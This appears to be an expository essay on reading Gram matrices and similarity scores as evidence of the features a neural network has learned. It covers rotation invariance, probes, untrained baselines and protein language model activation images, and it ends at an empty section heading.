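# Gram matrices and representation similarity as evidence of which features a neural network has learned

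## Features, activations and the question of evidence

The Gram matrix of a list of vectors is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of vectors i and j. In research on neural networks, the vectors usually hold activations, the numbers that a network's internal units produce when it processes an input. Pairs of inputs that produce similar activations tend to have large entries, so the table shows which inputs the network represents similarly. Some researchers inspect a single table, often as a picture, for signs that the network has learned a particular feature of its inputs, such as the shape of an object. Others compare the tables of two networks, or of a network and a brain, reduce the comparison to one score, and take a high score as a sign that both systems represent the same things. Both groups infer claims about features from patterns of similarity. The strength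 of such an inference depends on what the claim means and on what the pattern would have looked like if the claim were false.

### From pictures to a matrix

A network can be trained to sort pictures by colour. For *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) built a suitable set of pictures, in which each picture shows one of ten shapes, in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and tilt. The network consists of layers. The first takes in the pixel values, and each later layer takes in the output of the layer before it. Each layer is made up of units. A unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation for that picture. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer's outputs match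 the correct labels.

Recording the activations of a layer with p units on n pictures gives the representation matrix X, with one row per picture and one column per unit. Hermann and Lampinen used, among other networks, a version of AlexNet (an early and much-studied image classifier) with the last two hidden layers narrowed to 29 units each. Their 3,570 validation pictures would give a 3,570-by-29 matrix at either layer. Convolutional layers, which slide the same small filters across the picture, produce a stack of two-dimensional maps instead of a list. Researchers can flatten the stack into one long row, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, lay out X in the same way and also centre it by subtracting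 each column's mean over the inputs.

An invented matrix is small enough to check by hand. Suppose four pictures produce these activations in a layer of two units, whose values may be negative:

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | 2 | 0 |
| Red circle | 0 | 2 |
| Blue square | 0 | −2 |
| Blue circle | −2 | 0 |

Each column sums to zero, so the matrix is already centred. The sum of the two units gives the colour, since it is 2 for both red pictures and −2 for both blue ones. Unit 1 minus unit 2 gives the shape, with 2 for squares and −2 for circles. Neither unit gives the colour or the shape by itself, because unit 1, for example, is zero for both the red circle and the blue square.

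### What the word "feature" refers to

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) defines a feature as a property of the input, formally the value of some function of the input, f(I). One example is whether a sentence contains the word "cake". A feature in this sense exists whether or not any network represents it, which allows the researchers to test whether a network represents some features more strongly than others that it computes equally well.

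Much interpretability research instead locates features inside the network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that "feature" can mean an individual neuron, a linear direction in activation space or a node of a circuit, among other things, and attributes the ambiguity to a real disagreement about the right level of analysis. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. A vocabulary devised for reading Gram matrices as pictures makes finer distinctions. In this vocabulary, a primitive is a type of structure into which activations might decompose, such as a direction or a wave that runs along a sequence. A feature is one instance of a primitive, and a concept is a unit of meaning that the feature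 may or may not match. What Lampinen and colleagues call a feature is closer to a concept in this vocabulary.

Deep learning theorists also say that a network learns features when its neural tangent kernel changes during training, a usage that *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) presents alongside the others. This kernel is itself a table of inner products, with an entry for each pair of inputs, between the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights. The definition is exact, but a theorist can show that a network has learned features in this sense without being able to name any of them.

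Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace much of the confusion to a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal thing that does the representing, and its content, which is what it represents. Below, "feature" means the content, a property of the input, while "unit" and "direction" name possible vehicles. This usage lets us ask whether a feature is present separately from whether the network uses it. The definition that Barez and colleagues give rules this out, because under it a direction that an outside observer can read but the network ignores is not a feature.

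### Three claims in one sentence

"The network has learned colour" can mean that colour is readable from the activations, that colour has a direction or unit of its own, or that the network uses colour to produce its output. These claims are easy to confuse because they are often all true at once.

Readability is the weakest. Researchers usually test it with a linear probe. This is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a feature from the activations of one layer while the network's weights stay fixed. The probe's accuracy on inputs it was not trained on measures how well a linear rule can recover the feature from that layer. In the invented matrix, a probe can recover both colour and shape without error.

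A direction is a line through activation space, defined by a fixed weighting of the units. Colour has its own direction if activations move along that line when the colour changes but not when other features change. In the example, the direction that weights both units equally meets this condition for colour, although neither unit does on its own. Whether to expect features to align with individual units or with other directions depends partly on the layer. Where a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, the individual units are privileged axes, as Barez and colleagues explain. Elsewhere the units have no special status, and one could rotate the axes without changing the computation.

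Being able to read a feature from a layer with a linear probe is not enough to establish a direction for that feature. If the two-unit layer were replaced with one of four units, each active for exactly one of the four pictures, a probe could still recover colour and shape. But it could also recover any other division of the pictures, including the arbitrary one that groups the red square with the blue circle, so its success with colour would reveal nothing special about colour. The two-unit layer is more selective, because no linear rule on its activations can separate the red square and blue circle from the other two pictures. Whenever the rows of X are linearly independent, a linear probe can fit any labelling of those inputs, and Kornblith and colleagues note that some layers have more units than the training set has examples. The probe must therefore be tested on new inputs, preferably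 ones that vary in other respects. When Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to classify colour, they held out certain shapes and textures so that they could test it on kinds of objects it had not been trained on.

Feature directions need not be at right angles. In superposition, a layer encodes more features than it has units, which forces their directions to overlap and makes single units respond to several unrelated features. As Barez and colleagues stress, superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since units can respond to unrelated features for other reasons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations by combining a few directions from a large dictionary that it learns during training. Researchers use SAEs to look for directions without choosing the features beforehand, then examine the inputs that activate each direction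 to work out what it might represent.

Whether a network uses a feature is a causal question. Suppose the invented network's final step adds the two units and answers "red" if the total is positive. Shape then has as clean a direction as colour, but the network never uses it. An intervention shows the difference. Adding 2 to both units of the blue square's activations, (0, −2), gives (2, 0) and changes the answer to "red". Moving the original activations along the shape direction instead gives (−2, 0), the activations of the blue circle, and the answer stays "blue". Measuring X alone could not have revealed this, because X does not include the final step.

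Real classifiers show a similar gap between the features that can be read from their activations and the features that drive their output. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tend to classify by texture, whereas people go by shape. Yet *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that linear classifiers recovered shape from AlexNet's convolutional layers with 77.9% accuracy, compared with 65.6% for texture. The more readable feature therefore need not be the more influential one, although AlexNet may still make some use of shape, since a bias is only a tendency. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the distinction between readability and influence one of its principles, and adds that even an intervention with a clear effect does not establish what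 the affected component does.

Neuroscientists face the same ambiguity when they say that a brain area represents something. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) separate four properties of a neural response. A response is sensitive to a feature if one can infer the feature from it, specific if the feature accounts for most of its variation, invariant if other features make no further difference to it, and functional if later processing uses it. They measure the first two with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Sensitivity is the mutual information divided by the uncertainty in the feature, and specificity is the mutual information divided by the uncertainty in the response. If the four invented pictures are equally frequent, the whole two-unit layer has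 a sensitivity to colour of 1 but a specificity of 1/2, because half of its variation concerns shape. The sum of the two units has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. Sensitivity corresponds to whether a feature can be read from the layer, specificity and invariance bear on whether it has its own direction, and functionality corresponds to whether later processing uses it.

### What training added

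All three claims omit the word "learned" from the original sentence. A feature may be readable from a layer because the network learned it in training, or because the inputs already contained it and the layer passed it on. For example, a single pixel from inside the object reveals its colour, and a layer with random weights will usually map different pixel values to different activations, so the colour can be readable without any training.

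The remedy is an untrained baseline, the same measurement made on a randomly initialised network. Hermann and Lampinen could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. On a second set of pictures, each showing a large letter made from small copies of another, they recovered both letters from that layer with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Training a network to report one feature raised the accuracy for that feature, unless it was already at its ceiling, and lowered it for the others, though they stayed above chance.

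The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Hermann and Lampinen also made shape and colour perfectly correlated, so either one predicted the label. After training, colour was almost perfectly readable from AlexNet. Shape was also readable above chance, so a comparison with chance alone would suggest that the network had learned it. But at two layers, shape was less readable than it had been before training.

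It is not obvious which random network a trained network should be compared with. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared several random baselines for language models. One was the model before its first training step. For another, they redrew all the weights at random but matched the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix, because training can change the scale of the weights considerably, and scale alone may affect a measurement. A third kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent the words and word fragments of the input, and randomised the rest. Each baseline removes a different part of what training contributed, so a measurement on the trained network can exceed one baseline but not another.

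Comparing a trained network with an untrained one also doesn't show whether the trained network uses a feature. It may well rely on a feature that was perfectly readable before training, in which case it learned to use the feature without needing to learn to represent it.

### When an observation counts as evidence

An observation supports a claim only to the extent that it would be less likely if the claim were false. If a probe reads colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet, that is nearly conclusive evidence that colour is readable there, since a probe on a layer without colour information would score at chance. But it is almost no evidence that training made colour readable, because a probe on the untrained network gets the same score.

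Philosophers of science call the exact form of this comparison the Law of Likelihood. James Hawthorne's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states that evidence E supports hypothesis H₁ over a rival H₂ if and only if P(E | H₁) is greater than P(E | H₂), and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. If H₁ is "training made colour readable" and H₂ is "colour was readable all along", the perfect colour score has a probability close to one under both hypotheses. The ratio is therefore also close to one, so the score barely favours either hypothesis over the other.

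The law compares definite hypotheses, and "the network has not learned shape" is not very definite. It could mean that the network learned nothing or that it learned another feature that correlates with shape, and these predict different data. An untrained baseline addresses only the first possibility. Pohl and colleagues illustrate the second with apples. If every ripe apple in an experiment is red and every unripe one is green, a neural response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. The experimenter has to find ripe green apples and check whether the response still follows ripeness.

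Hawthorne notes that the classical school of statistics rejects the Law of Likelihood. Mayo (2026), in *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, asks instead whether the method could have exposed the claim as false if it was false. Data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it when the method had practically no chance of finding its flaws. The two approaches differ in statistics, but neither treats a result as good evidence for a claim if the result would have been the same whether or not the claim was true.

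Mayo's example is an experiment by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues. People and networks learned, without being told the rule, to sort objects by how their parts were arranged, such as one part above another. Both did well on new objects. Then the experimenters kept the parts but swapped their positions. People changed their answers and the networks did not, which suggests that the networks had relied on the parts alone. Their earlier success was not evidence that they had learned the arrangement, because a network that tracked only the parts would have given the same answers before the swap.

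## What a Gram matrix records and what it loses

Two sets of activations have the same Gram matrix, the table of inner products between the activations for each pair of inputs, exactly when one set is a rotation of the other. A Gram matrix can therefore support claims that hold equally for every rotated version of a layer, such as claims about the distances between inputs or what a linear probe can read. Rotation can change what each unit responds to, so the matrix alone can't support claims about single units.

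### Two tables from the same activations

The responses of a layer of p units to n inputs form an n-by-p representation matrix X, with one row per input and one column per unit. The input Gram matrix K = XXᵀ contains the inner products between rows, and the unit Gram matrix C = XᵀX contains the inner products between columns. An entry of C is large when two units are strongly active for the same inputs. For Hermann and Lampinen's narrowed AlexNet, with 3,570 pictures and 29 units, K would have more than 12 million entries and C would have 841.

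Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, describe the same choice geometrically. K describes the inputs as a cloud of points in a space with one axis per unit, and C describes the units as a cloud of points in a space with one axis per input.

Suppose that a layer of two units processes three pictures, one of a cat, one of a dog and one of both animals. Unit 1 is active for cats and unit 2 for dogs. The last three columns of the table give K:

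| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | K: cat | K: dog | K: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

C has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The diagonal entries are 2 because each unit is active for two pictures, and the other entries are 1 because both units are active for one picture.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it stretches. C stretches (1, 1) by 3 and (1, −1) by 1, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1. The eigenvalues of K are 3, 1 and 0. C and K always have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If Cv = λv, multiplying both sides by X gives K(Xv) = λ(Xv). Xv is nonzero when λ is nonzero, because its squared length is λ times that of v, so Xv is an eigenvector of K with the same eigenvalue. In the same way, multiplying by Xᵀ turns an eigenvector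 of K with a nonzero eigenvalue into an eigenvector of C. In the example, X maps (1, 1) to (1, 1, 2) and (1, −1) to (1, −1, 0).

The singular value decomposition of X is USVᵀ, where S is diagonal, each column of U has one entry per input, and each column of V has one entry per unit. Then K = US²Uᵀ and C = VS²Vᵀ. The squared singular values in S² are the eigenvalues that K and C share. But K does not depend on V, so it contains no information about how the patterns in U are distributed across particular units.

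### Centring and scaling

Researchers often centre X before taking inner products. They can also centre K without access to X by computing HKH, where H is the identity matrix minus a matrix whose entries are all 1/n. Kornblith and colleagues use this form.

Centring can change a Gram matrix considerably. Both units in the example have a mean of 2/3. After centring, the rows of C are (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3), so the entry for the pair of units changes sign. The uncentred entry could not be negative, because neither unit is ever negative. The centred entry is proportional to the covariance of the units, and in these three pictures one unit tends to be high when the other is low. The leading eigenvector of C also changes, from (1, 1), which measures total activity, to (1, −1), which contrasts cats with dogs. The interpretation of a Gram matrix's leading component therefore depends on whether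 the matrix is centred.

Scaling each input's activation vector to length one turns the entries of K into cosines. The entry for the cat picture and the picture of both animals becomes 0.71, the cosine of 45 degrees, or −0.32 if the vectors are centred before scaling. Scaling also discards the vectors' lengths, so the table no longer shows that the response to the picture of both animals was stronger.

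One can also scale the columns to unit length. If they are centred first, C becomes a table of correlations between units. This is the usual way to compare the responses of single units, but it also changes K in a way that depends on the choice of axes in activation space.

### The rotation theorem

Rotating the example's activations by 45 degrees gives a new layer:

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
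|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Dog | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Both | 1.41 | 0 |

K stays the same, so the inner product of the cat and dog rows, for example, is still zero. C becomes diagonal, with entries 3 and 1.

The rotation replaces X with XQ, where Q is an orthogonal matrix, meaning that QQᵀ is the identity. "Rotation" here includes reflections, which orthogonal matrices also describe. The input Gram matrix becomes XQQᵀXᵀ, which is still K, while the unit Gram matrix becomes QᵀCQ, which generally differs from C.

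Conversely, if X and Y have the same input Gram matrix K and the same number of units, then Y = XQ for some orthogonal Q. For any weights a₁ to aₙ, the squared length of the weighted sum of the rows of X is the sum of aᵢaⱼKᵢⱼ over all pairs of inputs. This depends only on the weights and K, so the same weighted sum of the rows of Y has the same length. We can therefore map each weighted sum in X to its counterpart in Y. The map is consistent, because if two sets of weights give the same vector in X, the difference between their sums has length zero in X and therefore also in Y. It is linear and preserves lengths, so it also preserves angles. This defines Q on the space that the rows of X span, and any orthogonal map between the remaining dimensions completes it.

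When the columns of X are linearly independent, the rotation is Q = C⁻¹XᵀY. *Graph as Point Set* (2024) gives a short algebraic proof for this case.

If the layers differ in size, one can add units that always output zero to the smaller one, and the theorem still applies. K therefore does not determine the number of units. For example, replacing the cat unit with two identical units, each active at 0.71 for cats, would leave every entry of the table unchanged.

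The theorem covers only the inputs in the table. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) prove a version for all possible inputs, but note that equal Gram matrices on a finite set of test inputs do not guarantee that the same rotation relates the two networks' responses to other inputs. Even if the Gram matrices match on every possible input, the rotation Q is determined only on the space that the activations span.

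### What K determines

K determines everything that depends only on lengths and angles. The squared distance between inputs i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ, which gives 2 for the cat and dog pictures and 1 for the cat picture and the picture of both. Multiplying each eigenvector of the centred K by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the position of every input along the corresponding principal component, up to sign and, where eigenvalues are equal, the choice of axes. The eigenvectors do not give each unit's weight in those components.

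K also determines what many linear probes will learn. *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) analyses a readout that learns by repeatedly adjusting its weights in proportion to its errors. Its final weights are a sum of the training inputs' activation vectors, weighted by the coefficients α = K⁺y, where y lists the correct answers and K⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of K. Its output for any input is the sum of that input's inner products with the training inputs, weighted by the same coefficients, so the output depends on the activations only through inner products.

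For a readout that should output 1 when a cat is present and 0 otherwise, the coefficients in the example are 2/3, −1/3 and 1/3. They give weights of (1, 0) in the original layer and (0.71, −0.71) in the rotated one, and both readouts are correct on all three pictures. So we can tell from K that a linear rule recovers "cat" from these activations, but not which units the rule uses. The result also holds for probes that penalise the squared length of the weights. It fails for probes that penalise the sum of the weights' absolute values to favour rules with few units, since the rotation raises that sum from 1 to 1.41.

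Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a score for the agreement between two networks' centred Gram matrices. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey and Lipshutz (2024) show that CKA measures how well the two networks' best linear readouts agree on average over a range of tasks.

Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) note in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* that when responses are noisy, as they are in brains, the distances between them determine how well a decoder can tell stimuli apart, provided the noise is equally strong in every direction and does not depend on the stimulus. If some neurons are noisier than others, it matters which neurons carry the signal, and uncorrected distances are not enough to predict how well a decoder will do. Even when the noise meets both conditions, they add, the distances do not show whether a few selective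 neurons carry a distinction or many neurons share it.

Bordelon and Pehlevan demonstrated this with recordings of about 20,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse viewing striped patterns. A random rotation of the responses preserved K and the readout's performance but gave the individual neurons different response curves. Because firing rates cannot be negative, they added to each rotated version the smallest baseline that kept all rates at zero or above. The real neurons were less active in total and more selective than those in the rotated versions, and neither difference could have been found from K.

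### Testing the claim that a network has a unit for a feature

K is no evidence that the network has a unit for cats, because the original and rotated layers have identical K but only the original has such a unit (unit 1). In the rotated layer, unit 1 has the same value for the cat and dog pictures, so it does not distinguish them. Unit 2 does, but it measures the difference between dog and cat, so it is zero for the picture of both animals, as it would be for an empty picture, whose activations would be (0, 0) in either layer. In terms of the Law of Likelihood, the likelihood ratio for these two layers is exactly one.

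In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) measured how rotation affects the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They counted a unit as a detector for a concept, such as a car or a colour, if the regions where it was most active overlapped sufficiently with the regions that people had labelled with that concept. After a random rotation of the units, the layer had detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts. The Gram matrix K does not change, because applying the same rotation at every position of the feature maps preserves all inner products between pictures.

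Losing the detectors also made little difference to classification. Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above on activations from a similar network, and accuracy reached 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones. A network can therefore lose its detectors and still keep the information they carried in a form that later layers can use.

Training can also reorganise a network's units while leaving K much as it was. Bertram and colleagues trained small networks to classify handwritten digits and added a term to the training objective that pushed units with the same preferred digit towards similar responses. CKA between modified and ordinary networks averaged 0.976, the same as between pairs of ordinary networks, but a measure of how the units were organised fell from 0.958 to 0.502. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%, although the modified networks did somewhat worse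 on heavily blurred digits.

The added term uses inner products between units' responses, which are the entries of C once each unit's responses have been scaled to length one. C is therefore the more natural place to look for facts about units, and it distinguishes the two cat-and-dog layers. But each entry of C sums products over all the inputs, so C doesn't record which inputs contributed. If we swapped the activations for the cat and dog pictures, unit 1 would become a dog unit and C would not change.

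K and C together still do not determine X. *Gram mates, sign changes in singular values, and isomorphism* (2023) studies pairs of different matrices that share both, some of which arise by reversing the signs of singular values. Reversing the smaller singular value in the cat-and-dog example only swaps the two units. The red and blue squares and circles of the previous section are a more serious case. Neither unit gave the colour or the shape by itself, and C was diagonal with two entries of 8. A rotation can turn that layer into one where unit 1 is √2 for red and −√2 for blue, and unit 2 is √2 for squares and −√2 for circles. K is the same, because rotating the units never changes it, and C is still diagonal with two entries of 8. A layer with a colour unit and a shape unit can therefore have the same two Gram matrices as a layer with neither. The difference appears only in X or in statistics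 beyond products of pairs, such as the sum of the fourth powers of each unit's values, which is 32 in the mixed layer and 16 in the other.

### Why comparisons ignore rotations

Despite these losses, researchers deliberately choose measures that ignore rotations because a rotation need not change what the network computes. If the next layer multiplies the activations X by a weight matrix W, then replacing X with XQ and W with QᵀW, where Q is a rotation, leaves the product XW unchanged. Two networks that differ only in this way compute the same function, so a measure that scored them as different would be misleading. Ignoring rotations also means ignoring the order of the units, which is arbitrary.

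Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should not ignore all invertible linear transformations, even though the next layer could undo any of them. They prove that a measure that ignores them all cannot distinguish between any two representations whose rows are linearly independent, so it is useless for layers with more units than there are inputs. Such a measure also discards the relative sizes of the principal components, which tend to be similar in networks trained from different random starting weights. With the usual random initial weights, an arbitrary linear transformation of the activations also changes the distribution of gradient descent training runs, whereas a fixed rotation does not.

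The argument for ignoring rotations depends on the next operation being linear. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero, acts on each unit separately. It doesn't change the original cat-and-dog layer, which has no negative values, but it changes the rotated layer's response to the cat from (0.71, −0.71) to (0.71, 0). The angle between the rotated layer's responses to the cat and the dog falls from 90 to 45 degrees. Two layers with the same K before a nonlinearity can therefore have different Ks after it.

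In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which invertible transformations before a nonlinearity can be matched by a transformation after it. For ReLU, these are only reorderings of the units combined with positive rescalings. To test this, they transformed the inputs to a ReLU in a trained image classifier, froze the layers up to that point and retrained the rest. Accuracy fell much less after random reorderings and rescalings than after random rotations.

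If nonlinearities make individual units special, separately trained networks might also arrive at similar units. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, paired the units of two networks to maximize the correlation between their responses, then gradually rotated one network's activations. The correlation fell as the rotation increased, even for networks with different architectures or training sets, so their units were more alike than chance would explain. But the match is only partial. Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. When they did this by reordering and rescaling the units, accuracy fell by less than 10% at all but one of the layers they tried, while an unrestricted linear map barely lowered it.

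Whether a rotation destroys anything of interest therefore depends on where in the network it happens. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the concept-detector test on a ResNet-50, a deeper image classifier, and rotation again reduced the number of interpretable units. Rotation had no such effect in a version without the ReLU at the output of each block, but that version had far fewer interpretable units to begin with.

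## Reading a single Gram matrix as a picture

The rows of a representation matrix can come from one sequence instead of separate pictures. A language model has an activation vector for every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text, and a protein language model has one for every amino acid in a protein. The Gram lens displays the input Gram matrix of these vectors as an image. Repeating structure can be visible at a glance, before anyone has chosen a feature to test for. But a visible pattern may come from the sequence, the network's architecture or what the network learned.

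### How to make the image

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, or residue, in the chain. ESM-C 300M, a 30-block transformer from the company EvolutionaryScale, learned to fill in missing letters in these strings. Each block updates the vector at every position, partly through attention, which computes weighted averages over positions. A residue's activations therefore depend on the letters around it as well as its own.

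For a protein of n residues, the n activation vectors after one block form the rows of X. We centre X, scale each row to length one and plot the n-by-n table of cosines between rows as a heatmap.

Centring removes what all positions share, so a feature that is equally active along the whole protein does not appear in the image. It also makes every entry depend on the rest of the protein, since a longer sequence has a different mean. Scaling stops a few residues with very large activations from dominating the image. For the enzyme adenylate kinase, images made without scaling are much less informative. Many proteins have a few residues whose activations are nearly perpendicular to those of all the others, and these activations were often very large before scaling.

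### The pattern that each structure produces

Suppose that the activation vector at position s is a sum of perpendicular directions of length one, each multiplied by the strength of a feature at that position. In the inner product of positions s and t, the terms that mix different directions are zero, which leaves

K(s, t) = f₁(s)f₁(t) + f₂(s)f₂(t) + …

The image is then a sum of simpler images, one for each feature. We can work these out separately and return to scaling later.

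An on/off feature has strength 1 in some stretches of the sequence and 0 elsewhere. The product of its strengths at two positions is 1 only when both positions lie in active stretches. Three active stretches therefore produce a grid of nine filled rectangles.

A feature whose strength rises and falls as cos ωs contributes

cos ωs · cos ωt = ½ cos ω(s − t) + ½ cos ω(s + t).

The term in s − t is constant along lines parallel to the main diagonal, and the term in s + t is constant along lines perpendicular to it. Their sum looks like a checkerboard with gradual transitions between the squares.

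If a further direction carries sin ωs, the two together contribute

cos ωs · cos ωt + sin ωs · sin ωt = cos ω(s − t).

The activations now move around a circle at a steady rate, so similarity depends only on how far apart two positions are. The image has diagonal stripes, one period apart.

With a period of six positions, ω is 60 degrees. The last two columns of the table give one row of each image, the row for position 1:

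| Position t | cos ωt | sin ωt | Cosine only | Sine and cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.25 | −1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

With the cosine alone, the rows for positions 1 and 5 peak at position 0, and the rows for positions 2 to 4 peak at position 3, so the bright areas line up in columns. With both waves, the row for position 1 peaks at position 1, and the peak moves one column to the right with each new row, forming a stripe.

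Sharper stripes need more dimensions. If a pattern repeats every seven positions and positions in different phases have zero cosine similarity, the layer needs seven perpendicular directions, one for each phase. A sine-cosine pair needs only two, but the cosine similarity is still 0.62 one position away from a stripe.

With position embeddings, the vectors many transformers use to mark word order, the answer is known in advance. One common scheme uses sine-cosine pairs at many frequencies, so the Gram matrix entry for positions s and t is a sum of terms cos ω(s − t), and the matrix is constant along every diagonal. Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, plotted the cosines for this scheme and for the learned position embeddings of three language models. GPT-2's were also periodic. In BERT, only nearby positions were similar, and the image had a break at position 128.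 They traced the break to BERT's training, which used texts of 128 tokens before moving to 512. A simplified relative of BERT that they trained gave a similar image without the break. To check the images, they also used linear regression to predict each position from its embedding. The average error was about 1 position for GPT-2 and 34 for BERT.

### What the images of a protein model show

An alpha helix is a stretch of protein coiled like a spring, with about seven residues to every two turns. The UniProt protein Q8VD04 consists mostly of long helices, and its image from ESM-C 300M has diagonal stripes at every seventh residue. Pairs of residues that fall between the stripes have vectors that are far from perpendicular, so the pattern is closer to a sine-cosine pair than to seven separate directions. This protein and layer make an unusually clear image, but every long-helix protein examined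 had the same stripes in many layers. Similarity also fades slowly along each helix and from one end of the protein to the other.

Bacteriorhodopsin has several helices that cross a cell membrane, joined by loops. After block 24, the image of its Gram matrix divides cleanly into helices and loops, with the seven-residue stripes inside the helix blocks. Alternate helices, which cross the membrane in the same direction, tend to be more similar to each other.

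Outer membrane protein A of the bacterium *E. coli* is a barrel of flat strands. In later layers, the image of its Gram matrix separates strands from loops and long loops from short ones, and strands that run in the same direction resemble each other. A fine checkerboard covers the strands, where successive residues point alternately into and out of the barrel. At a period of two, sin ωs is zero at every position, so a checkerboard and diagonal stripes are the same pattern, and the image cannot show whether one wave or two produced the pattern.

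Transporters of the major facilitator superfamily consist of two similar domains, one after the other. Their images have an extra diagonal, offset by the length of a domain, whose entries pair each residue in one domain with its counterpart in the other.

Adenylate kinase is a more typical protein, without such repetition. Its image partly agrees with its contact map, a table of which residues lie close together in the folded protein. Where two segments run side by side in the same direction, the contact map has a short stripe parallel to the main diagonal, and many of these stripes also appear in the later layers. Segments that run in opposite directions give stripes perpendicular to the diagonal. The contact map has several large ones, but they are almost absent from the image. If the activations represented only closeness in space, both kinds of stripe should appear. Another possible explanation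 is that segments running in the same direction have similar surroundings in the same order, which would produce only the parallel stripes.

SAEs trained on a related model, ESM-2, learned features that fit these patterns. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained the SAEs in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* and built a viewer, InterProt, to inspect them. They found several narrow helix features instead of a single general one, such as one for the start of a helix and another for helices buried inside the protein. Other features follow the direction in which residues point. They also defined a class of periodic features, which are active in more than ten short regions per protein, with over half of the gaps between activations taking the same two values.

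The Gram lens shows the whole pattern of helix stripes but does not identify the features behind it. An SAE identifies individual features, but recovering the stripes from one would require finding every feature that contributes to them. The comparison is loose because ESM-2 and ESM-C are different models. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* now describes SAEs for a 6-billion-parameter model from the same family as ESM-C 300M. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 labelled all 16,384 features of one of these SAEs, 3,096 of them as structural motifs and 284 as repeats.

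### An offset diagonal without learning

A model that assigns an independent random vector to every possible six-residue segment has learned nothing about proteins. There are 20⁶, or 64 million, such segments, so the same one rarely occurs twice in a protein by chance. Random vectors in many dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, with cosines typically about 0.03 from zero in 1,000 dimensions. The image for an ordinary protein is therefore little more than the main diagonal.

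If the protein consists of two identical domains of 200 residues, the segment at position s is the same as the one at position s + 200. The two positions get the same vector, so a perfect offset diagonal appears. The image correctly shows that the protein repeats, but in this case the diagonal is almost no evidence that a network has learned anything about domains.

Real transporters are harder to explain with this model, because their two domains are not identical. If the domains agreed at 30% of positions, independently, a segment of six would match exactly with a probability of 0.3⁶, or about 1 in 1,400, and the diagonal would disappear. It returns if the model instead gives each combination of a letter and a place within the segment its own random vector, then adds up the six vectors. The cosine between two segments is then roughly the share of letters that match, which averages 0.3 along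 the offset diagonal and about 0.05 elsewhere if the 20 letters are equally common. So an offset diagonal between imperfect copies still doesn't prove learning, although a strong one between very different copies would be hard to explain this way.

Training could also produce the diagonal without the network representing a domain. Transformers trained to fill in missing residues can look up a missing residue in another copy of the same motif, even if the copies differ somewhat. A network that copies this way may have similar activations at matching positions in any repeated sequence. However, Nainani, Reimer and colleagues conclude in *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction* that protein models do recognise domains and use them to predict contacts. The transporter images could plausibly reflect similar domain recognition, but the diagonal alone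 doesn't distinguish it from copying.

### Different features behind the same image

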